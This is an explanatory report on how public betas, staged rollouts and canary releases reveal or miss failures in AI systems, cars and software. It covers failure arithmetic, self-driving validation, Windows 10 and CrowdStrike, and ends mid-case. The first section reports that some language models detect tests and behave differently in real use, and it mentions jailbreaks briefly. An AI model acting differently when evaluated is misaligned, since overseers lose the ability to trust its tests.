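# What rapid public beta expansion reveals and hides about AI system risk

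## What a public beta is and how a failure comes to be noticed

A public beta is a product released to ordinary users while its maker still describes it as unfinished or under test. Software companies have released betas for decades, and makers of AI systems now do the same with chatbots and partly self-driving cars. They usually defend the practice by saying that real users find failures no laboratory would find, so an early release makes the product safer sooner. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says bluntly in its statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

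Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large online services, explains that some defects surface only under real traffic because test environments differ from the live service and tests probably miss some situations. Language models pose a further difficulty because some can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a large international review of AI safety. Even months of laboratory study could therefore show mainly how such a model behaves during tests, rather than in real use.

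A user can run into a failure without anyone noticing it. How well a release works as a test depends on whether someone notices failures and reports them, whether the company understands the reports and acts on them, and what kind of release it is.

### What limits an early release

People use several terms for an early release as if they meant the same thing. They differ in what holds the release back.

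A public beta is a product released to users with a label that tells them to expect faults. The label doesn't limit how many people use the product or how long the testing lasts. IBM's engineers spoke of an "A" test and a "B" test from at least the 1950s, and both took place before the product was manufactured. Customers became involved later, and by 1984 one small publisher was charging people $49.95 to test a "pioneer edition" of its word processor. Google kept the beta label on Gmail until July 2009, long after it had become an everyday tool. Tesla used the same label for driver-assistance software that it began sending to customers in 2020.

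A staged rollout limits a release to a percentage of users. The company raises that percentage in steps and can stop between them. This is easy for an online service because the new code runs on the company's own servers, so nobody has to install anything on customers' machines. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application. By that definition, the company sometimes performs up to 70 launches a week.

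A canary release is the first step of a staged rollout. A small part of the service (the canary) runs the new version while the rest (the control) stays on the old one, and engineers compare the two to decide whether to go further. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners carried underground. The birds are small and breathe fast, so poisonous gas overcame them before it overcame a person. Unlike the birds, users in the canary group are no more sensitive than anyone else, so the protection comes from the group's small size and from having a control to compare it with.

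An access tier sets users' level of access based on who they are, so vetted organisations get one level and the general public another. For example, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI first released its model GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in a programme named Daybreak Access. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days. The model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities were to stay with a small group of trusted testers.

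Companies often combine these. A product can carry a beta label and go out to one percent of users, all drawn from people who asked for it. Because selected testers volunteered or were chosen by the company, they differ from later users and use the product differently. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose AI models, acknowledges that a staged release may not reveal every possible use. It recommends that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, so that the release reveals a wider range of uses. Drawing testers at random from all users would also avoid the problem, but an access tier cannot do this because its purpose is to choose who gets access.

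### GPT-2 and the idea of iterative deployment

The AI industry's best-known early experiment with staged release fits none of these types neatly. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, announced GPT-2, a model that writes passable paragraphs. OpenAI had built the model in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At first it released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

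OpenAI worried that people would misuse the models for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that larger models write more reliably, so the gaps between releases left time to study the smaller models and apply the findings to the larger ones. Four research institutions got legal agreements or special access so they could study the models in the meantime. OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of abuse. It saw people discussing misuse, mostly people with little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. It found no sign that anyone was writing code to carry out such plans.

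GPT-2's staged release limited the capability of the model available at each stage but never the number of users, because anyone could download whichever size was out. This also made each step irreversible, since OpenAI could decline to publish the next model but could not take back copies people had already downloaded. A developer can also lose the ability to withhold a model. In 2022, Stability AI began by offering its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, and the model leaked 12 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses this episode as a warning. According to the same paper, substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years.

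Solaiman and colleagues reported "minimal evidence of misuse" during the nine months, and were careful not to overstate this finding. Skilled groups, such as those working for governments, are hard to watch, and forum monitoring would mostly miss them. The lack of observed misuse was therefore good evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about anyone else.

OpenAI later turned the experience into a doctrine it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing each system as it comes, learning from how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next. In its statement of principles, OpenAI says it once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practise by treating current systems with far more caution than their power seemed to call for, and OpenAI says it handled GPT-2 this way. It now expects a continuous series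 of more useful systems, each of which teaches something about making the next one safe. The doctrine's other aims include giving society time to adapt and getting the benefits to people early. Those aims might justify a release that revealed no failures, so they should be considered separately from the claim that releases help find failures.

Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave the same history with a sharper verdict in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). He said the worry over GPT-2 was misplaced in retrospect, but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which he called "one of the most important things we've figured out". He added that iterative deployment was not meant as the company's only safety strategy.

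Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote the 2019 report, had already objected to this account. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*, he holds that the GPT-2 release was itself incremental, with lessons shared at each stage, and that the caution was justified. The 2019 report supports him on the first point, since using small models to decide about large ones is effectively iterative deployment. It is harder to settle whether the caution was needed, because nine uneventful months would look much the same whether it prevented harm or was unnecessary.

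OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is the newest statement of the doctrine. OpenAI had let some of its staff use a model built to work alone for long periods, and they saw failures that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and restored limited access. It concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

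Here, use did reveal faults that testing had missed, but the users were closely monitored employees whose access the company could cut off at once. The episode supports putting a system into limited, supervised use before a wider release. It gives no reason to think that a million members of the public would have found the same faults faster, or that anyone would have heard about the faults they found.

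OpenAI, the main advocate of learning from use, now treats it as one safeguard among several and has since called for more safeguards before release as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any of the most advanced training runs that use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. By 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI was also arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

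### Five steps from occurrence to action

The programmer Eric Raymond gave open-source developers an older version of the advice in 1997: "Release early. Release often. And listen to your customers." The last sentence matters most. For the operator (the company running the product) to learn from a release, a failure has to occur, someone has to notice it, someone has to report it, and the operator has to recognise a pattern and act on it.

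A hypothetical supermarket adds a feature to its delivery app that picks a replacement when an item is out of stock. Very occasionally, the feature replaces nut-free biscuits with biscuits that contain nuts.

The failure can occur only when someone orders the nut-free biscuits on a day when the shelf is empty. Each order is one exposure, meaning one unit of use in which a failure could occur. For a car the unit might be a mile driven, and for a chatbot a conversation or a day of use by one person. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per exposure. Supermarket staff could place two hundred trial orders and never hit the bad combination, while a hundred thousand customers would probably hit it before long. This is the main sound argument for releasing early. But a trial can understate the failure rate if its testers are selected. If the supermarket offers the feature to volunteers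 first, the parents of allergic children may be exactly the people who leave it switched off.

Someone then has to notice the failure. Most people who receive the wrong packet have no allergy, so they eat the biscuits without reading the label. A friend's child who visits and eats one is a bystander, someone exposed to a system's risks without using it or agreeing to it. If the child falls ill, the parents may suspect the biscuits but have no reason to suspect an app they have never heard of. Some failures of AI systems are just as hard to notice. For example, a chatbot's wrong answer can look right to someone who doesn't know the answer.

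People who notice a failure don't always report it. A customer who spots the nuts may just put the packet aside, or complain to the driver. The report rate is the share of failures that someone notices and reports to a party able to act, so the complaint counts only if the driver passes it on. Some people also have a motive to keep quiet. Outside auditors with early access to an AI model might fear losing that access if they share unflattering results, a worry that *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* raises about staged releases. A user who has found a jailbreak, a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, may well want it to keep working.

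Even if a few reports arrive, someone has to notice that they describe the same problem. One might come through the refund form and another by telephone, and the clerks might file both under "wrong item", along with thousands of complaints about squashed bread. Patterns can be missed in automatically collected data too. Google's guidance gives the example of a new version that fails on 20 percent of requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic. The error rate across the whole service is 1 percent, and the errors are "barely visible" on the overall chart. They become obvious once engineers plot each version separately.

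In Google's example, a server can also count its own failed requests, so nobody has to notice or report them. But the supermarket's computers would have counted the biscuit order as a success, because the biscuits arrived on time and the payment went through.

Last, the operator has to act. The response delay is the time between the arrival of enough reports and the operator fixing the fault or halting the release. The supermarket could switch the feature off in minutes, but its managers might argue for two weeks about whether a few biscuit complaints justify it. A carmaker may be able to send an over-the-air update, which is new software that reaches vehicles or devices already in customers' hands without a workshop visit. This shortens the repair but not the time spent deciding whether to act.

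Adding users directly helps only by making a failure more likely to occur. If the supermarket doubles its customers, it can expect about twice as many bad substitutions and perhaps twice as many reports, but the share of bad substitutions that get reported stays the same. That share could even fall, because people who just want their groceries tend to report faults less often than the enthusiasts who join early. The help desk also has twice as many complaints about bread to read, and twice as many customers receive the wrong biscuits during those two weeks of argument.

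A defender of early release could answer, correctly, that a bigger crowd is more likely to include the one person who understands what has gone wrong, such as an allergy nurse or, for an AI model, a security researcher. This has happened often enough in software. But that person helps because of their expertise, and a company can invite nurses or security researchers without enrolling everyone else.

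In a common-cause failure, a single event triggers the fault for many users or vehicles at once, so the number in use has little effect on whether the failure occurs. Suppose the supermarket's product database loses its allergy information overnight, and every biscuit substitution the next morning risks sending a customer something they are allergic to. A million orders in the months before would have given no warning, because the event had not yet happened. The number of customers mainly affects how many people the failure reaches that morning.

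## The arithmetic of rare failures, user numbers and rollout speed

The nut-free biscuit fault probably wouldn't appear in the supermarket's two hundred trial orders, but it probably would in a hundred thousand real ones. Basic probability theory lets us calculate how likely each outcome is and how much a test without failures can prove. The same arithmetic, applied to a growing number of users, shows how much harm a fast rollout can do when the company is slow to respond.

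### The chance that a failure appears

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of exposures. One exposure passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. If the exposures are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The second form is easier to use because it depends only on np, the expected number of failures. It is accurate when p is small, because 1 − p is then almost exactly e^(−p).

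A chatbot fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 0.1 percent chance of appearing in ten thousand laboratory test conversations. In a beta with a million conversations, the chance is about 10 percent, so the beta will probably end without the fault appearing. The chance rises to 63 percent at ten million conversations and 95 percent at thirty million. If the finished product then handles ten million conversations a day, the fault will appear about once a day.

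In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA give an extreme example from aviation, a computer system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such equipment.

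That limit does not apply to a consumer product. Ten million copies would produce the first failure after about 1,000 hours, or six weeks, but it would happen to a customer.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose n exposures pass without a single failure. The failure rate may still be above zero, so the useful question is how high it could be without making the clean record very surprising. The usual standard for "very surprising" is a chance of 5 percent. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np ≈ 3, and therefore

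p < 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million clean conversations, a company can claim a failure rate below three in a million. That sounds good until the product reaches the public and people hold a hundred million conversations with it, because 300 failures would still be consistent with the clean beta. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many clean conversations. (Some researchers try to get round this by forecasting rare failures from the most extreme results in a small sample.)

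Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in the RAND report *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, the same figure the rule of three gives. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then without a death. By the rule of three, this ruled out only death rates more than about 200 times the human one.

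A distance of 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance, so it would have only a 5 percent chance of finishing without one. A fleet twice as safe would have about a 22 percent chance. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a company whose cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers would have to drive them 11 billion miles for an 80 percent chance of proving that they are safer. If the cars are 5 percent safer, the distance is 215 billion miles.

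Common harms are far easier to measure. A fleet must drive 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that its injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash to show the same for crashes. A company with a modest fleet can therefore learn a good deal about ordinary crashes while knowing almost nothing about deaths.

The hundred-car fleet was a generous assumption in 2016, but Waymo's driverless taxis alone now cover more miles in a year than it would. A carmaker that tests software in its customers' cars can cover far more. A million cars, each driven 30 miles a day, would cover 11 billion miles in about a year. This is probably the best statistical case for a public beta of driving software. But about 100 people would die during the test even if the cars were as safe as the company hopes, compared with about 124 if people drove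 the same miles. If the cars were less safe than human drivers, the death toll would be higher than 124, and the company may need months of data to find out.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, which starts from an assessor's prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose an assessor has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another s hours without one is then

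t / (t + s)

After a program has run for some time without failure, it has an even chance of running that long again without failure. A program that has run for a thousand hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another thousand, but only about a 9 percent chance of lasting another ten thousand. Even odds of lasting a billion hours require a billion hours of testing without failure, or some other good reason to trust the program before the test begins.

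### Fixing faults as they appear

A company that finds a fault normally fixes it, so a beta should make the product safer as well as measure how safe it is. The early gains can be large. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, a program still failed on 98 percent of inputs after its first fix. The second fix brought this down to 11 percent and the third to 0.26 percent, but the next three only brought it down to 0.08 percent.

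This happens because users run into frequent faults first. Once engineers have fixed those, the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one helps less. Littlewood and Strigini show the same slowdown in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

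The faults that remain can cause errors very rarely. E. N. Adams published data on several large software systems in 1984, and according to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in them caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. On a million machines that run all day, each of these faults would cause about 200 errors a year, spread among about 200 owners. A large enough group of users does reveal such faults, but fixing any one of them barely improves the system's overall reliability and may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini add that in some large systems, engineers eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

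### The price of growing quickly

So far, we have treated the number of exposures as fixed. In a real release, it keeps growing while the company works out what has gone wrong. A simple model shows the effect. The model is not from a published study, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a release starts with N0 users and grows exponentially, so that it has N0·e^(gt) users after t days, where g is the daily growth rate. Each user has a small chance λ of suffering the failure on any given day. Adding up the days gives the expected number of failures by day t:

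F(t) = λ·N0·(e^(gt) − 1)/g

Users report a share q of the failures, and the company recognises a pattern once it has k reports. That takes k/q failures on average. Setting F(t) equal to k/q and solving for t gives the day of recognition, T:

T = ln(1 + g·k/(q·λ·N0))/g

The company then needs L days to fix the fault or halt the release, so the total is F(T + L). This works out as

(k/q)·e^(gL) + λ·N0·(e^(gL) − 1)/g

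In the first term, k/q is the number of failures needed to recognise the pattern, and e^(gL) is the factor by which the user base grows during the response delay. The second term is the number of failures in the first L days after launch, which is usually tiny because few people are using the product then.

Now let λ be one in a million, so that a person would use the product for about 2,700 years before encountering the fault. Users report one failure in ten, the company needs five reports, and the release starts with 10,000 users. The number of users doubles every week in one scenario and every four weeks in the other.

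| Users double every | Pattern recognised | Users on that day | Failures if the response takes 28 days | Failures if the response takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| week | day 63 | 5 million | about 800 | about 55 |
| four weeks | day 195 | 1.2 million | about 100 | about 51 |

Both releases have had about 50 failures by the time the company recognises the pattern, because it needs five reports and one failure in ten is reported, however fast the failures occur. By chance, the fifth report might arrive after 30 failures, or after 80. Growth does speed up detection. The fast release reaches five reports more than four months sooner than the slow one, and if the number of users had stayed at 10,000, the company would have waited almost 14 years.

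The speed of growth matters afterwards, during the delay before the company responds. With weekly doubling, a 28-day delay allows four doublings, which take the total from 50 to 800. With doubling every four weeks, the same delay allows only one, which takes it to 100. If the company responds within a day, the two releases end up with almost the same total.

The fast release had 800 failures, but it also had about eight times as much use as the slow release, so each day of use was no more dangerous. If the product does people a lot of good, the extra use may be worth it. This is a weaker defence of the fast release if its purpose was to find faults, because the company had enough reports to recognise this fault after 50 failures and didn't need the other 750.

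Stopping growth helps even before anyone has a fix. If the company in the fast release stopped adding users on day 63 but kept serving the existing five million, it would have about 190 failures by the end of the 28 days instead of 800. This is a strong argument for a staged rollout, provided someone stops the rollout when the fifth report arrives.

The failure rate hardly affects the total. If the fault were ten times rarer, the company would recognise it later, with more people using the product, and would still end up with about 800 failures. The report rate matters much more, since halving it doubles the total. The model overstates growth over long periods, because no product can double its users forever. Once growth levels off, failures accumulate at a steady daily rate.

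The model also assumes that the reports contain enough detail to reveal a pattern. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that decides whether to let a self-driving car carry out its plan or to intervene. If a log records only that the monitor was wrong four times, the monitor may have intervened four times without need or missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse records can lead an assessor to dangerously overestimate a system's safety, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

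### Unusual testers and shared causes

The formulas treat early exposures as a fair sample of later ones, which can be badly wrong when testers are selected. For example, a chatbot might give a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations about medicine doses. If the early testers are mostly programmers, and only one in a thousand of their conversations is about doses, the fault occurs once in ten million of their conversations. If one in twenty of the general public's conversations is about doses, the rate is 50 times higher. A million conversations in the beta would probably show no dangerous answers, but the next million, from the public, would contain about five.

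More testers of the same kind would barely help. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) similarly argues that a summer of safe driving is poor evidence about winter, and that a single test car cannot sample every region where a future fleet will operate. A company can correct for such differences by recruiting testers who ask about medicine or by driving in the snow, but only if it knows which differences matter.

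Common-cause failures break the assumption of independence. Suppose the triggering event, such as a citywide power cut, happens on average μ times a day. The chance of seeing it during a test of D days is

1 − e^(−μD)

As with the supermarket's lost allergy data, the number of users doesn't affect the result. If the event happens once in three years, a six-month beta has about a 15 percent chance of including it, whether the company has a hundred cars in the city or ten thousand. Spreading the same cars over ten cities would improve the odds of catching local events, because each city has its own power cuts. It would not improve the odds of catching an event that hits every city at once, such as a faulty update.

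Engineers have made serious mistakes by assuming that failures are independent. One way to protect a critical computer is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote, in the hope that two will never be wrong together. Butler and Finelli consider versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If a shared weakness raised the rate to once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would still believe the system was about a thousand times more reliable than it was.

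Programs written by different people can share weaknesses. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard, so different people's programs tend to fail on the same ones. A fleet of cars with identical software lacks even the partial protection that different programs provide.

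A record without failures can also be weaker evidence of reliability if the tests may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies an assessor who suspects that the tests are related. In one of its examples, additional tests without a failure eventually lower the assessor's confidence that the software is reliable enough, because a very long run of successes can also be a sign that the tests keep repeating much the same thing. This problem disappears if the assessor has good reason to think the software may contain no faults at all.

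### Harms that surface late

In the model, a user can notice and report a failure on the day it happens, but some harms take months to show. If a harm becomes visible D days after the failure, the reports also arrive D days later, and the multiplier e^(gL) becomes e^(g(L + D)).

If harm takes twelve weeks to appear in the slower release, where users double every four weeks, and the response takes another 28 days, users double four times during the total delay. The number of failures rises from about 100, the figure for immediately visible harm, to about 800, the same as for the faster release with immediately visible harm. When the fix arrives, many of the 800 people affected don't yet know they have been harmed.

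Some faults also surface late because nobody does the thing that triggers them until the product has been in use for a while. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, followed a large operating system for two years after its release and found that the mix of triggers changed. A two-month beta of such a product would have sampled only the early mix. Doubling the number of testers would have measured that mix more accurately without showing how it changed later.

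### Updates and the value of a safe record

All of these calculations describe a product that stays the same, but developers usually change the product during a public beta, since that is part of the beta's purpose. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) argues that any change to a line of code or a neural network's parameters invalidates claims based on safe operating hours. He calls the habit of making such claims "toxic groupthink".

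If miles driven on one software version told us nothing about the next, a company that updates often would have hardly any evidence of safety. A fleet that drives a million miles a day and gets new software every month would complete about 30 million miles on each version. By the rule of three, even a month without a death would show only that the death rate was below 10 per 100 million miles, which is about nine times the human rate. The company could run the fleet for ten years without getting a better bound.

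The objection is serious because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no limit to how much a bad fix can damage reliability. But resetting the count to zero after every change is too strict. Bishop and colleagues accept that their basic method needs an unchanged product in unchanged use, but they argue that if a company can show convincingly that an update makes the product no less safe, it can count the earlier safe operation too, and any error will be on the side of caution. The main difficulty is showing that the update is harmless. This may be feasible for a small change to a simple system, but it's much harder for a retrained neural network, where one round of training can alter behaviour almost anywhere.

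Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that earlier calculations left out everything engineers know before road testing begins. Including that knowledge can greatly reduce the test distance required. In one calculation that Bishop and colleagues cite, the distance falls from RAND's 275 million miles to 69 million, but only for someone who is already 90 percent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. Few people could justify that much confidence in a new self-driving car.

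Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after twenty years and denied that it set a single numerical limit for all software. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests practical, so the main doubt had moved from the number of tests to whether the simulation was realistic and could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Bishop and colleagues also answer the broader claim that operating experience proves little. They agree that it can't prove a tiny failure rate over a product's whole life before wide release. But they say it can support a more modest claim, such as 95 percent confidence that nothing will go wrong during the next stretch of operation, which they call the confidence horizon. If that stretch passes safely, it becomes new evidence to support a longer one, so a company can justify expanding step by step.

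The calculation of how far ahead a clean record supports confidence starts with the probability, before any operation, that the system has no dangerous faults. It assumes the worst about everything else, including that any fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to cause a failure soon. With a prior probability of 92 percent, a clean record supports 95 percent confidence that the system will avoid dangerous failures over five times as much future operation. With 82 percent, the supported period is only as long as the past record, and with 50 percent it is a fifth as long. To have the same confidence over a hundred times the past record, an assessor would need to start at about 95 percent, so the record would have added almost nothing.

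The method suits simple machines in controlled places, such as a driverless truck in a mine. According to the paper, it is unlikely to work as it stands for a complicated car on public roads, except during a short early period, because nobody can seriously claim that such a car is likely to have no faults. A single accident also destroys all the confidence the method has built up. A chatbot makes some sort of mistake every day, so the method could at most apply to one carefully defined and very serious kind of failure.

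It still shows how growth shortens the time that a safe record covers. The horizon is an amount of operation, such as miles or conversations, so a bigger fleet reaches it sooner. With the 92 percent starting point, one safe year supports five more if the fleet stays the same size. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, Bishop and colleagues calculate that one safe year supports only about another year and a half.

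Their formula gives a shorter horizon when extended to exponential growth. New operation then reaches five times the past total after about 2.6 doublings, however long the product has been running safely. If users double every four weeks, the horizon is about 72 days. If they double every week, it is 18 days for as long as the doubling continues, so a company that reviews its safety evidence once a month would pass the horizon before every review.

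## Software released in stages: what canaries catch and what gets past them

Companies that run large online services check the evidence far more often than once a month. At Google, an automatic system checks hundreds of thousands of changes a day and can fail a new version after a few minutes of bad results. Staged rollouts probably work most easily for ordinary software, because computers count many of the failures and engineers can usually restore the old version quickly. Even so, some of the biggest outages of recent years happened at companies that already staged their releases.

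### How a canary release works

An online shop that wants to replace the software behind its price pages could install the new version on a few servers, send those servers 1 percent of the traffic, and use the rest as the control.

The engineers could instead switch everyone to the new version and compare today's errors with yesterday's. Google considers this risky because many other things change over time. People shop differently on a Monday than on a Sunday, so the engineers might blame the new version for a change in customers' habits.

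Next, the engineers choose what to measure. Google suggests a dozen metrics at most, and for a service like this one it favours failed requests and slow responses, because users notice both. Processor use is a worse choice, since it can rise without affecting customers. Failed requests can also mislead. If someone posts a mistyped link to the shop on a popular forum, the servers will return thousands of "page not found" errors that have nothing to do with the new version. Limits that are too strict produce false alarms, and engineers who get too many start to ignore the canary or switch it off.

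The canary also has to run long enough, and at a busy enough time of day, to encounter the conditions that cause problems. A team that releases once a week can watch each canary for days, but one that releases twenty times a day can't, especially since Google advises running only one canary at a time.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes how Google automates the decision. The release tool specifies which servers have the new version and which are the control. The service gathers at least five minutes of data and runs a series of checks, such as whether the new version crashes significantly more often than the old one. If any check fails, the whole canary fails. The service returns only a pass or fail, with no confidence score, so that the release tool can immediately continue, go back to the old version or call an engineer. After a pass, the company can give the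 new version more traffic and compare again.

Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need a formal review. They also report a noticeably higher rate of such reviews among groups at Google that don't use it. They don't give the two rates, and teams that adopt a safety tool may be more careful in other ways. The developers considered a cleaner experiment, in which they would let some failed canaries through to see what happened, but decided that the damage from an outage depends on too many other things for the result to be clear.

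The navigation company Waze estimates that canaries can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users notice, according to *Canary analysis* by Davidovich and Chamley. Not every release goes through a canary. At CloudKitchens, over 80 percent do, and over 95 percent for the most critical services, according to *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* by Dauginis and Chen.

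Engineers can also overrule a canary, and Davidovič and Beyer mention some who ignored a failed result and released the broken version. A less obvious risk arises because the system learns what is normal for each program. If an engineer assumes the alarm is wrong and keeps retrying a bad release, the system eventually treats the bad behaviour as normal and lets it pass.

### What a 1 percent canary can detect

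Suppose a service handles ten million requests an hour, and one request in a thousand fails for ordinary reasons. In an hour, a 1 percent canary receives 100,000 requests and should have about 100 failures. Chance typically moves that count by about 10 in either direction, since the standard deviation is roughly the square root of the expected number.

If the company sets its alarm at three standard deviations above normal, which is 130 failures, a harmless release will set it off only about twice in a thousand times. A fault that adds 40 failures, or one for every 2,500 requests, will set it off about 80 percent of the time. More generally, the smallest increase in the failure rate that this canary will usually detect is

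d ≈ 4·√(b/n)

where b is the ordinary failure rate and n is the number of requests the canary receives. The control group is so large that its own random variation hardly matters.

| Canary runs for | Requests it receives | Smallest fault it usually detects |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8,300 | 1 in 700 requests |
| 1 hour | 100,000 | 1 in 2,500 requests |
| 1 day | 2.4 million | 1 in 12,000 requests |
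| 1 week | 17 million | 1 in 32,000 requests |

Random variation in the number of failures grows with the square root of the number of requests, so a fault a tenth the size takes a hundred times as long to detect. A fault that breaks one request in a million would cause 240 failures a day across the whole service, and the canary would need about 18 years to detect it.

A canary can detect a failure much sooner if it looks different from all the others. Suppose the new version sometimes shows a price of zero, which never happens otherwise, and the engineers are counting zero prices. Then there is no background noise, and by the detection formula three expected failures give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. The canary would need 30 hours instead of 18 years. A well-chosen metric can therefore matter much more than a bigger canary, but the engineers have to guess in advance what might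 go wrong.

A full release, with a hundred times the traffic, would produce in 36 seconds the evidence that the canary produces in an hour. As with a fast-growing release, most of the extra harm would come during the response delay. If the company needs ten minutes to restore the old version, the fault that adds 40 failures an hour to the canary causes about 7 more failures there during that time, compared with nearly 700 in a full release. The canary's main benefit is that fewer requests fail during the response delay.

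### Windows 10 and the reports that Microsoft overlooked

In October 2018 Microsoft paused an update to Windows 10 after two days because it had deleted some customers' files. These customers had redirected a personal folder, such as the one for documents, to a new location but still had files in the old folder. The update deleted the old folder and everything in it (Redmond Channel Partner, *Microsoft*, 2018).

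Microsoft deliberately started the rollout slowly. In *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders* (2018), the company explained that only people who clicked "check for updates" in their settings could get the update. It put reports of data loss at one in 10,000 installs. The true rate was probably higher, since this figure counts only reported losses.

At that rate, a hundred million installs would have led to about 10,000 reports of lost files, so the slow start and quick pause prevented a lot of harm. But withdrawing the update couldn't restore the files that early users had already lost. Many of those users may not have thought of themselves as testers, since someone who clicks "check for updates" may just want the latest security fixes.

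Microsoft could have caught the fault sooner. According to bit-tech's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update fixed, Microsoft claims* (2018), members of the Windows Insider programme, who test versions before release, had reported the deletions months earlier, and Microsoft had apparently ignored the reports. Microsoft had also skipped the programme's final test group, the Release Preview ring, according to Neowin's *Windows 10 October 2018 Update issues highlight flaws in Microsoft's seeker deployment* (2018).

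It is unclear whether the extra ring would have helped. If a fault hits one install in 10,000, a ring of 30,000 similar machines has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. Someone at Microsoft would still have had to take the report seriously, and the company had already had that chance with reports from earlier testers. An automatic count of failed installs might have missed the fault, because an update can finish normally and still delete a folder.

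Microsoft said it had investigated every report of data loss, and this time it sent the corrected version to Insiders first. It resumed the wider release on 13 November (Microsoft, 2018).

### CrowdStrike's unstaged file

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, runs deep inside Windows so that it can block attacks early. New versions go through long internal testing and a Microsoft certification process. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files that describe suspicious behaviour to look for, so that customers get protection from new attacks quickly. It regarded these files as configuration data, not code, and didn't stage their release.

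CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a new version of the program from February 2024. One of its templates for describing attacks had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm at first because the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, in the company's tests and in the first several files it sent to customers. The program therefore never looked up the missing value.

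On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike released a file that made its software check the 21st value in a list against a specific value. The list had no 21st value, so the software tried to read past the end and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's tool for checking such files before release had approved this one because the tool was built on the assumption that the software would supply all 21 values.

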